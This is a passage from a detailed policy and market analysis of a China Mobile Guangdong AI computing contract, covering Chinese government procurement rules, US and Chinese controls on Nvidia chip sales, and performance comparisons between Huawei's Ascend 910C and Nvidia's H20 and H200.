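The condition depends on where a product comes from, regardless of its brand. In a notice on procurement policy, Shanghai's finance bureau and industry commission (2026) define an imported product as one made outside China's customs territory that enters the country through Chinese customs. Taiwan is outside that territory, and Nvidia has most of its accelerators made there, so an Nvidia card sold on its own would normally be an import. But if a Chinese factory built a server around the same card, the server would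 be a Chinese-made product with a foreign chip inside, and an import exclusion that applied only to whole servers might not cover it.

### Which buyers the law covers

The preference for Chinese goods comes from Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Government Procurement Law (Chinese and English Text)* (2002), which took effect in 2003. The article requires government purchasers to buy domestic goods, construction and services. They may buy foreign goods only if they cannot get what they need in China on reasonable commercial terms, if they will use the goods abroad, or if another law or regulation allows it.

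A purchaser that wants imports also needs permission. Wang (2026), a Chinese lawyer at Mizuho Bank, quotes the separate rules on imported products in *中国政府調達市場の最新動向*. Under Article 4 of those rules, purchasers should buy Chinese products, and officials review any import that a purchaser says it really needs. A government body that has not gone through this review therefore excludes imports almost by default, and the exclusion need not reflect any view of a particular foreign product.

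The law covers purchases that "government departments, institutions and public organizations" make with fiscal funds, if the purchases are on an official list or exceed a set value. "Institutions" are public bodies such as state universities and hospitals. The *Implementing Regulations of the Government Procurement Law* (2015) define fiscal funds as money under government budget management, including loans that a public body repays from its budget. The 2014 revision kept the same kinds of buyer and preference for domestic goods, according to a summary by the legal site China Justice Observer.

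Article 10 does not oblige China Mobile to buy Chinese equipment for its own network because, although the state controls it, it is a company that earns its own revenue. Its tenders instead follow the Law on Bid Invitation and Bidding and its internal purchasing rules. That law also covers government construction work that goes out to tender, so a government data center's building and computers can come under different laws.

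Where the Guangdong exclusion came from therefore depends on who the purchaser was. If China Mobile Guangdong was supplying a government agency, the agency had to follow Article 10 and would have needed a reason to accept imports. Such contracts are easy to recognize when their text is public. For example, the contract between Pudong Big Data Center and China Mobile Shanghai cites the Government Procurement Law in its opening lines.

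If China Mobile Guangdong was buying for itself, the exclusion came from company policy or from government pressure outside the procurement law. The company had already committed to using only Chinese chips in its planned national AI network, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). MLex also reported that state telecoms companies had occasionally bought foreign chips because customers wanted them, so the carriers once had some freedom to choose.

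### What counts as a Chinese product

For more than two decades, purchasers had to prefer domestic goods without a clear definition of them. The CECC, a US commission that monitors China, described the 2002 law as a framework that left the definition to later rules. KPMG (2025) noted in a client alert that the definition was still missing in December 2024, when the finance ministry published a draft standard. The State Council General Office (2025) issued the final version as notice 34 on 28 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. TechNode's report came less than six weeks later, so the Guangdong tender may have opened under the old rules.

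Notice 34 contains three tests for a domestic product:

- **Production in China.** Materials or components must become a new product, with a new name and use, inside China's customs territory. Assembly can be enough, but packaging, labeling and simple painting or polishing are not.
- **Chinese components.** Components made in China must account for a minimum share of the product's component costs. Officials will set this share separately for each type of product.
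- **Key parts and processes.** For certain products, manufacturers must also make specified components, or carry out specified steps, in China.

Only the production test applied when the notice took effect. The finance ministry and the industry regulators have five years to set the other requirements, and each requirement will have a transition period of three to five years. A product that passes the production test counts as domestic until the component rule for that product takes effect.

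Notice 34 does not on its own keep Nvidia's chips out of government servers. A server assembled in Shenzhen around imported accelerators could apparently pass in 2026, because assembly turns the components into a different product. Factories in bonded zones, where companies can process foreign goods before paying import duty, also count as being in China, according to guidance from the finance and industry ministries (2025). The component and key-part tests could exclude Nvidia's chips later, if officials set them strictly enough.

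The notice also protects foreign companies that manufacture in China. Purchasers may not specify a brand, restrict where a brand is registered or who owns it, or treat suppliers differently because of their investors' nationality. A government tender under notice 34 therefore should not have required the Ascend 910C by name, although a bidder could have offered it. If the Huawei model names listed by TechNode came from the tender itself, either the purchaser was not subject to these rules, as China Mobile would not be, or it broke them.

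### A worked bid comparison

When domestic and non-domestic products compete, evaluators score the domestic product as if its price were 20% lower. The purchaser still pays the full price if that bid wins. Zhou notes in *New Procurement Rules Favor "Made in China"* that a domestic product can therefore cost up to 25% more than a foreign one and still match it on price. For example, a domestic bid of 125 million yuan is scored as 100 million.

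Most computing projects combine many products. Under notice 34, if domestic products make up at least 80% of the supplier's total product cost, evaluators take 20% off the whole bid. Below 80%, the supplier gets no reduction, according to the Shanghai notice. Shanghai includes the cost of services in the total but counts only goods toward the domestic share, which makes the threshold harder to reach for projects with a lot of installation and support.

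The table applies Shanghai's formula to three invented bids for a project the size of the Guangdong contract. It assumes that the tender accepts imports.

| Bid | Price offered | Cost of Chinese goods | Cost of foreign goods | Cost of services | Chinese share | Price for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese system | 155 million yuan | 120 million | 0 | 20 million | 86% | 124 million |
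| Chinese system with some foreign parts | 155 million yuan | 105 million | 15 million | 20 million | 75% | 155 million |
| System built around foreign accelerators | 130 million yuan | 40 million | 60 million | 20 million | 33% | 130 million |

The all-Chinese system has the lowest scored price, although the purchaser would pay 25 million yuan more for it than for the system with foreign accelerators. The middle bid's share is just below the 80% threshold. If its supplier replaced 7 million yuan of foreign parts with Chinese ones at the same cost, the bid would reach the threshold and its scored price would fall by 31 million yuan. A supplier just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to replace a few foreign switches or storage devices, even if Chinese ones cost somewhat more.

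Price is usually only part of the score, so a much better foreign system could still win on technical quality. If a tender excludes imports, however, the evaluators never compare an imported system with the others. The 20% reduction can still matter in such a tender because some goods made in China may fail the domestic-product standard.

### China Mobile Guangxi's declaration

China Mobile's Guangxi subsidiary bid for the second lot of the regional government's cloud tender on 20 May 2026. It certified that all 18 products in its bid were domestic, using the standard declaration form attached to notice 34. On the form, bidders give each product's manufacturer, factory address and share of Chinese components, and list any key parts and processes completed in China.

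The carrier left the form's placeholders, such as "(prescribed share)" and "(key component)", in the fields for components, key parts and processes. The form allows this because officials had not yet set those requirements. The carrier therefore claimed Chinese production for its servers, switches and storage, but not for the accelerators inside the servers.

The factory address on the form may not be where workers assembled the machine, because the instructions require it to match the manufacturer's business license. The address for KunTai's computing server is room 301 on the third floor of a building in Beijing's Haidian district, which sounds more like an office than a server factory. The purchaser cannot ask for further proof if the form is in order. If someone disputes the claim, finance officials can demand purchase contracts and assembly records, and a supplier that lies to win a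 contract faces legal penalties.

When a winning supplier benefits from the domestic preference, the purchaser has to publish the declaration with the result. For the Guangdong project, that declaration would still be useful because it would give the server's manufacturer and model, which are often enough to identify the accelerator. But the requirement applies only to government procurement, so there may be no such declaration if China Mobile Guangdong was the buyer.

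In the second lot of the Guangxi tender, the regional information center asks for Chinese general-purpose processors in 11 of the 13 AI servers, but it explicitly requires Chinese accelerators in only one. For the accelerators in the other 12, it sets minimum speeds and memory sizes. A supplier could meet these minimums with Chinese cards, and the declaration suggests that China Mobile Guangxi wanted to present its whole bid as domestic.

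The center does not state an origin for the processors or accelerators in the first lot. The accelerators must be faster and have more memory than a 910C, and each needs links of 1,800 gigabytes a second to the other cards in its server. These requirements match the published specifications of Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Even with the sparse rating halved, the required speed is more than four times what Xu's figures imply for Huawei's Ascend 950. The document is a preview of the tender, so the center may have changed the requirements later, and it does not show what any supplier offered. Still, it is hard to see which Chinese card the center could have had in mind.

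### Rules for state-funded data centers

Unlike Notice 34 and the procurement law, the strictest reported rule on AI chips has no publicly available official text. On 5 November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. The article, which Free Malaysia Today published as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), relied on two unnamed sources. They said that regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

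The sources did not identify the regulators and did not know whether the instruction applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. China's internet regulator and its economic planning commission did not respond to Reuters. One source gave the example of a private company's project in a northwestern province that had received state funds and planned to use Nvidia chips. The company had put the project on hold before breaking ground.

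This instruction could have affected many projects. Reuters found over $100 billion of state funding for AI data centers in government tenders since 2021, and most Chinese data centers had received some public money. The instruction also came three months before the Guangdong report, so it may plausibly explain the import exclusion. But the report does not mention public funding, and it is unclear whether regulators would treat a state-owned carrier's own revenue as state funds.

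Later articles described the instruction more firmly than Reuters had. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* describes a complete ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded projects and omits the doubt about where it applied. It also mentions an August 2025 requirement that data centers source at least half of their chips in China. If both accounts are right, the government went from a partial quota to a full exclusion for some projects in about three months.

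### The approved-chip list

The government's list of approved AI chips has a clearer official basis. On 26 May 2026 two state bodies, one that evaluates information security and one that evaluates technology for protecting state secrets, published their first security assessment of AI chips. Nine chips from seven Chinese companies passed, according to *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026). They are Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. The certification lasts three years.

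The list helps purchasers decide what is safe to buy, but it does not legally ban other products. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) describes the assessment system as an increasingly important reference for government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* goes further, calling the approvals a de facto procurement catalog. Such a list can steer purchases because an official who buys from it has less to explain if something goes wrong.

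Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip designers, is missing from the list, as are Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Their chips did not necessarily fail. Companies choose whether to submit their products, a source told the *South China Morning Post*, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025, Cambricon had joined Huawei on a separate state procurement list for Xinchuang, a long-running campaign to replace foreign hardware and software in sensitive computer systems.

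The May list cannot have determined the Guangdong contract, because it came out more than three months later. The December list is more likely to have influenced it. Huawei was one of only two AI chip suppliers on that list, so a cautious state buyer in January 2026 would have had very few officially endorsed options. This might explain why the purchaser chose Huawei over other Chinese suppliers, but there is no evidence that it used the list.

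### The planned 80% share

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that government agencies were drafting a program to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. People familiar with the plan said that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips, but that discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

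The total was older news than the 80% share. In January 2025, when officials presented guidelines for national data infrastructure, they had already predicted around 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). That figure was a forecast of all the investment the guidelines would bring about, not a government budget. Bloomberg's sources expected government debt and state investment funds to cover most of the cost, with bank loans and private capital covering the rest.

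By July, some reports described the plan as if it were settled. Fortune (2026) wrote that China "is allocating" the money and that domestic companies "will" supply at least 80% of core technologies, but it credited the 80% share to Bloomberg. Several articles that give the figure may therefore rely on one source. In September, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported that work on the network was speeding up, which supports the existence of the program but not the 80% share.

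The 80% target is also hard to reconcile with the instruction of November 2025. If every new state-funded data center already had to use only Chinese AI chips, a largely state-funded program would not need to allow up to 20% foreign technology. Perhaps the 80% covers other equipment as well as chips, or the earlier instruction applied only in some places, a possibility Reuters had left open. The target is unrelated to the 80% threshold in notice 34, which only determines whether a bid receives a price reduction.

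### Foreign chips in public purchasing records

Public bodies kept buying restricted American chips while these rules were tightening. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the US research group C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted, US-designed AI chips for 11.94 million yuan (about $1.7 million). The buyers were in six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Kunming and Xiamen.

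Universities and public institutes made these purchases even though Article 10 covers them. C4ADS found that they used their academic status to justify the imports. This is consistent with the law, which lets a purchaser import equipment that it cannot reasonably get in China. The American chips were often part of large orders with many products and suppliers, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

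One supplier's name can indicate little about the rest of an order. For example, Peking University Health Science Centre awarded a contract for a hospital AI platform that combined a Huawei server with an Nvidia network switch and Dell storage. A headline could accurately have said that a leading Chinese university had chosen either Huawei or Nvidia.

C4ADS describes the 56 chips as procured, but one of its four published examples is a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, for two A800 accelerators and ten gaming cards. It is unclear whether the total includes those 12 chips. An awarded contract also does not prove that the supplier delivered the goods. Outsiders cannot easily check the count because C4ADS, which wants stricter enforcement of US export controls, provides the underlying documents only on request.

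The amounts are also small. All 56 chips cost less than 8% of the Guangdong contract, and Wang puts total Chinese government procurement at more than 3 trillion yuan a year. C4ADS looked for restricted American chips and did not count the tenders that excluded them, so its findings cannot show how common exclusion was. Most of the period also came before notice 34 took effect, and the November instruction was about data centers, so it may not have covered a few accelerators in a university laboratory.

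Even so, the purchases are good evidence against a uniform national ban. Some public bodies could still order American chips in late 2025, and the Guangxi preview suggests that a regional government was at least considering very similar hardware in 2026. The import exclusion in the Guangdong project was therefore either specific to that project or carried over from a policy that applied to it. It would have kept out Nvidia cards imported separately, and probably also those inside Chinese-built servers if the purchaser meant it to cover the servers' main components. Huawei's competitors would then have been other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Hygon.

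## What Nvidia could sell to China when the contract was awarded

Even if the Guangdong tender had accepted imports, new shipments of Nvidia accelerators would have needed US permission to export and Chinese permission to import. In early February 2026 the two governments were close to allowing a few private internet companies to buy one model, the H200, but state-owned carriers had no comparable way to buy it.

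The contract was probably awarded by 9 February, when TechNode reported it, and bidders would have chosen their hardware earlier. If the tender took about five weeks, as China Mobile's supernode purchase did that autumn, it opened in the first days of January. Under US regulations at that point, license applications for H200 sales to China still faced a presumption of denial.

### US permission to export

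Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the US export limits, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a license for that chip too. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia put the cost of surplus stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion. The government granted some H20 licenses in August 2025, and President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under those licenses, less than three times the value of the Guangdong contract.

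On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports, formalized the change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia still needed a license for every sale, but from 15 January the agency would review H200 applications case by case.

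The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so the limit at FP16 is about 1.3 petaflops. The accelerators described in the first lot of Guangxi Information Center's cloud tender would score about 36,000, so an application to export them would still face a presumption of denial.

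An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers. For each chip model, the total computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will secure the chips, list any Chinese customers who will use them remotely, and confirm that no military user will get access.

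The conditions on remote users would have been awkward for a carrier that rents computing power to many customers. The agency expected the new policy to bring only about 100 more applications a year, so applying was hardly a routine way to buy about 200 accelerators.

The rule does not mention the 25% payment, which the government collects as a tariff. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the United States simultaneously raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring H200s from Taiwan to the United States, where the tariff applies and the laboratory can test them, before sending them to China.

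Even the largest buyers were still waiting in early February. The US government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve a license for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which cited Reuters on 4 February. Nvidia's annual report mentions a license granted on an unspecified day in February for small amounts of H200s to specific customers. The license had brought in no revenue by the time the report came out.

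### Chinese permission to import

Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases of the H20 since the summer of 2025. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings against state enterprises or private companies using the chip for government or national security work. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* reports that the guidance steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the H20 and led to widespread cancellations.

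In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*, which cited the *Financial Times*. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to comply with US export rules, so the main obstacle to selling it there was on the Chinese side.

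Beijing's position on the H200 changed several times in January 2026. On 8 January, Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q* reported that officials planned to allow some purchases for commercial use. According to its unnamed sources, officials would bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises because of security concerns, but would consider requests for exceptions.

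About a week later, customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter China. Officials also told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary, such as for research with universities, according to HotHardware's *China Allegedly Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. Zakomoldina noted that Reuters' sources could not say whether the ban was temporary or whether it covered existing orders.

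By 23 January, Chinese regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare H200 orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). On 28 January, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the three companies could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. Other companies were waiting for approval.

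MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that these approvals required buyers to purchase Nvidia's chips and domestic ones in a fixed ratio, apparently seven to three. According to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*, another source told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing orders.

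| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US | Requires a license for H20 exports to China |
| August 2025 | US | Licenses some H20 sales |
| August 2025 | China | Urges companies to avoid the H20, above all for government work |
| September 2025 | China | Tells large internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D |
| 8 December 2025 | US | Announces H200 sales to approved customers, with a 25% surcharge |
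| Mid-January 2026 | China | Tells customs agents that H200s may not enter |
| 15 January 2026 | US | Begins case-by-case review of H200 licenses |
| 28 January 2026 | China | Approves H200 purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| February 2026 | US | Licenses small amounts of H200s for specific customers |

The US decisions are in official documents, but most of the Chinese ones are known only from unnamed sources. China's commerce ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the H200.

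### State carriers and private internet companies

On 9 February, China Mobile Guangdong would have needed an exception from Beijing to import H200s, because it belongs to a state-owned enterprise. A government agency buying through the carrier would probably have needed one too. Nvidia would then have needed a US license covering the carrier and its remote users. There is no sign that China Mobile sought either permission. It had already promised to use only Chinese chips in its planned national AI network.

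The H20 was hardly a better option. Some Chinese customers could get it under the US licenses of August 2025, but Beijing had warned most strongly against using it for the kind of work a carrier does for government. A supplier might still have had H20s that entered China before the license requirement, and a couple of hundred would have been enough for a small project. Old stock is therefore the most plausible way Nvidia hardware could have reached this one, though the state customer would still have had to ignore its own government's advice.

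ByteDance was in a much better position because both governments had agreed in principle to let it buy H200s, although Nvidia and Washington were still arguing over the terms. Reuters reported in *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February. A private company could therefore reasonably wait for Nvidia, order Huawei's chips, or do both.

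Being private did not guarantee approval, however. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, observed that the first approvals went to the companies with the greatest computing needs, while smaller firms were turning to domestic suppliers. A private company that needed only 200 accelerators might well have bought Chinese ones in February.

An order from ByteDance would therefore be better evidence of how buyers rated Huawei against Nvidia. But under the 70:30 condition, ByteDance could have made some of its domestic purchases to get permission to buy H200s.

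### Nvidia's China sales through December 2026

In its forecast of 25 February, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing in China in the following quarter. It had stopped making H200s in response to China's de facto ban, but was restarting production by its GTC conference in March. Jensen Huang said there that Nvidia had orders from many customers in China, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*.

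Orders did not lead to deliveries for several more months. By May, Washington had cleared 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the retailer JD.com and the computer makers Lenovo and Foxconn. Nvidia had not yet supplied any of them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In mid-July a US official said that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reported in August.

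Washington also cleared a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE in July, according to The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips*. ZTE is a major supplier to China's carriers, but its US license would not exempt them from Beijing's restrictions on state-owned enterprises.

Nvidia's sales of licensed data center products to China peaked in the autumn and then stopped. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of these products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no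 reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Earlier that month Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because the $2.4 billion divided among 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far less than an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sales or the number is too high. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so Nvidia would already have needed US licenses to send the chips there.

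A US rule that took effect on 19 November also requires data centers abroad to have a license to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule affects Chinese companies that rent Nvidia hardware overseas instead of importing it, but it would not have affected a platform installed in Guangdong.

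### The July 2026 survey of executives

A Bloomberg Intelligence survey suggests that many private companies were still buying foreign accelerators in mid-2026. Executives said that domestic products took 30% of their accelerator budgets and that they expected this share to rise to 46% over the next 12 months (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*). Foreign suppliers would still have slightly more than half.

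The survey covered 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Gao does not list telecoms carriers or government bodies among the sectors, so the results cannot be applied directly to China Mobile. With so few respondents, a few different answers could noticeably change the average. The 46% figure also reflects what the executives planned, and 80% of them said their infrastructure spending was already over budget. Gao does not explain whether larger companies counted for more in the averages.

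The present share of 30% implies that about 70% of the money went to foreign accelerators when Nvidia was shipping almost none to China, so it is unclear what the executives were counting. Some companies may have bought chips already in the country, which would fit the survey's finding that H20s were becoming harder to find. Others may have included capacity rented abroad. The survey is therefore better evidence that private buyers still wanted foreign chips than of how many Nvidia was selling them.

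### Whether later changes affect the judgment about February

The summer deliveries do not make Nvidia a realistic competitor for the Guangdong contract. A bidder in January would have had to promise hardware that neither government had cleared for a state carrier, then wait about six months for it even if it received the same treatment as ByteDance. The November halt is also irrelevant to the choice, because nobody could have known about it in February.

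Beijing's reported plan allowed exceptions for state-owned enterprises, so an approval for China Mobile dated January 2026 would show that Nvidia had a real chance of being considered. A tender document inviting bids that used H20s already in China would show the same for that chip. Neither document has surfaced, and either would conflict with TechNode's report that the project excluded imported equipment.

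## How Huawei's Ascend systems compare with Nvidia's

The Guangdong project excluded imports, so the buyer did not have to compare the Ascend 910C with Nvidia's chips, but the comparison helps in judging what it got. On paper, the 910C is much faster than the H20 and somewhat slower than the H200. The ranking can change in practice because some jobs depend more on memory than on peak speed, and most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips first.

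### Chip against chip

The 910C figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and most of the H200 figures come from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The H20's memory sizes and link speed come from LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), and its peak speed and power are Nvidia's published ratings.

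| | Ascend 910C | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at FP16 | 0.78 petaflops | 0.148 petaflops | about 0.99 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 96 or 141 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4.0 or 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Link speed, each direction | 350 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Power | about 1,300 W, with its share of the system | 400 W, chip only | 700 W, chip only |

The power row mixes two measures because searches found no reliable figure for a 910C on its own. BestHub, an industry blog, quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of close to 500 kilowatts for a 384-chip system, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, also about 1.3 per chip, so power use per chip is closer than the table suggests when the rest of the system is included for both.

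Training depends mostly on peak speed, because the chips process large batches of text at once and use each number they fetch from memory in many calculations. They also have to combine their results after every step, so link speed is the next constraint in a large cluster.

Inference, or running a trained model, has two stages. Reading the prompt depends on the chip's peak computing speed, as training does, while writing the answer usually depends on how fast the chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory.

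A rough calculation shows where the limit changes. At FP16 a parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations per token, so writing for one user takes one operation per byte fetched. In the time it takes to fetch a byte, the 96-gigabyte H20 can do 37 operations, the H200 206 and the 910C 244. Serving a second user at the same time adds another operation per byte but no extra fetching of parameters. The H20 therefore runs short of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and below that number a faster processor would hardly help. (Real models complicate this. Each user's conversation takes up memory as well, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token.)

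The H20 can therefore serve models well despite its low peak speed. In tests that LMSYS published, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, generated up to 271 tokens a second for a single user on one server with eight H20s. In a separate test, it reportedly reached 383.7 on Nvidia's much newer B300, which was 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak speed at the precisions used, but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. Serving a single user is the most favorable case for the H20.

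The 910C should be much faster than the H20 at training or reading long prompts because its peak speed is more than five times as high. The H20 could be as fast or faster at writing answers to a few dozen users because it has at least 25% more memory bandwidth. The H200 is better than the 910C on every performance figure in the table.

### More chips and more power

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's 2025 system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 B200 chips, each with more than three times the peak speed of a 910C. Huawei's system links 384 chips and reaches 300 petaflops to Nvidia's 180, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Huawei's system also has about 3.6 times as much memory and 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth.

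Forrester estimates that the Huawei system uses 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's, which works out to about 2.3 times the energy per operation at peak speed. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the energy per operation at 2.6 times Nvidia's. Both comparisons are with a Blackwell system that Nvidia could not sell in China, so they overstate Huawei's disadvantage against the H200.

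Some of the extra power goes into the links. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, which are too far apart for copper cables at these speeds, so it sends data through optical modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 14 modules per chip, 5,376 in all. BestHub counts another 1,536 for the network that connects the system to others, which brings the total to the 6,912 that Forrester reports.

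The links between cards are a strength, however. The older 910B sent data between cards at 64 gigabytes a second, according to *MindVL* (2025), a paper about training a model on Ascend chips. Lingqu connects 910Cs at more than five times that speed.

### Huawei's own test

The most detailed results for the 910C come from the 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, after converting it to 8-bit numbers. They used 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix384 system, 96 to read prompts and 160 to write answers. Memory attached to the system's general-purpose processors held intermediate results for reuse.

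The paper reports its own tests only for Ascend. Its Nvidia figures are published results from DeepSeek and from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. These results cover the H100 and the H800. The H100 is the H200's predecessor, with the same peak speed but less memory, and the H800 is a version of the H100 for China.

| Chip | Who ran the test | Reading, tokens per second per chip | Writing, tokens per second per chip | Writing, per teraflop of peak speed |
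|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Huawei and SiliconFlow | 5,655 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100 | SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, production service | DeepSeek | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, performance test | DeepSeek | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

The higher reading speed in the paper's summary, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly over the chips. The H100 would reach 7,417 on the same assumption. The writing speeds for the 910C and the H100 assume that 70% of the tokens the model predicts in advance are correct.

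An H100 was about 11% faster than a 910C at reading prompts and 12% faster at writing responses. The 910C did better only when each result was divided by the chip's peak computing speed. That ratio is a fair measure of how well the software uses the processor, but it favors a chip with a low peak speed when memory limits performance. Dividing the writing speeds by memory bandwidth instead puts the H100 about 7% ahead.

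Forrester missed this distinction and described the 910C's speeds as better than the H100's. It also put the chip's performance about 33% below Blackwell's, although its peak performance is about 31% of a B200's, or 69% lower.

The comparison is imperfect in other ways. The 910C handled 96 requests at a time and the H100 handled 128, and a larger batch usually raises total output. The H800's production figures come from real users, whose requests vary more than those in a test. So the results support only the claim that a 910C with carefully tuned software comes close to an H100 on a model that suits the Huawei chip.

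Huawei's strongest result is in communication between chips. DeepSeek-R1 consists partly of many small sub-networks, called experts, spread over different chips. With 256 participants, sending data to the experts took 152 microseconds on Huawei's system and 194 on Nvidia's H800s, and collecting their results took 149 and 360 microseconds respectively. However, the reported bandwidth on Huawei's system fell as the number of participants grew. Converting the model to 8-bit numbers did little harm, since its scores on 16 tests were all within about two points of those from DeepSeek's own service.

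### What outsiders have measured

Searches found no independent test that runs the same model on a 910C and on an H20 or H200. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) comes closest by promising a comparison of Huawei hardware with the H200 and B200 under identical conditions. It also analyzes a recording, credited partly to Huawei, of DeepSeek V4 running on the newer Ascend 950DT.

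The firm itself later tested a related chip, the 950PR. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed how long the chip's cores waited for data and used the delays to work out which cores share resources. The test provides independent evidence about the design of Huawei's newer chips, but it can't show how fast the Guangdong platform would be.

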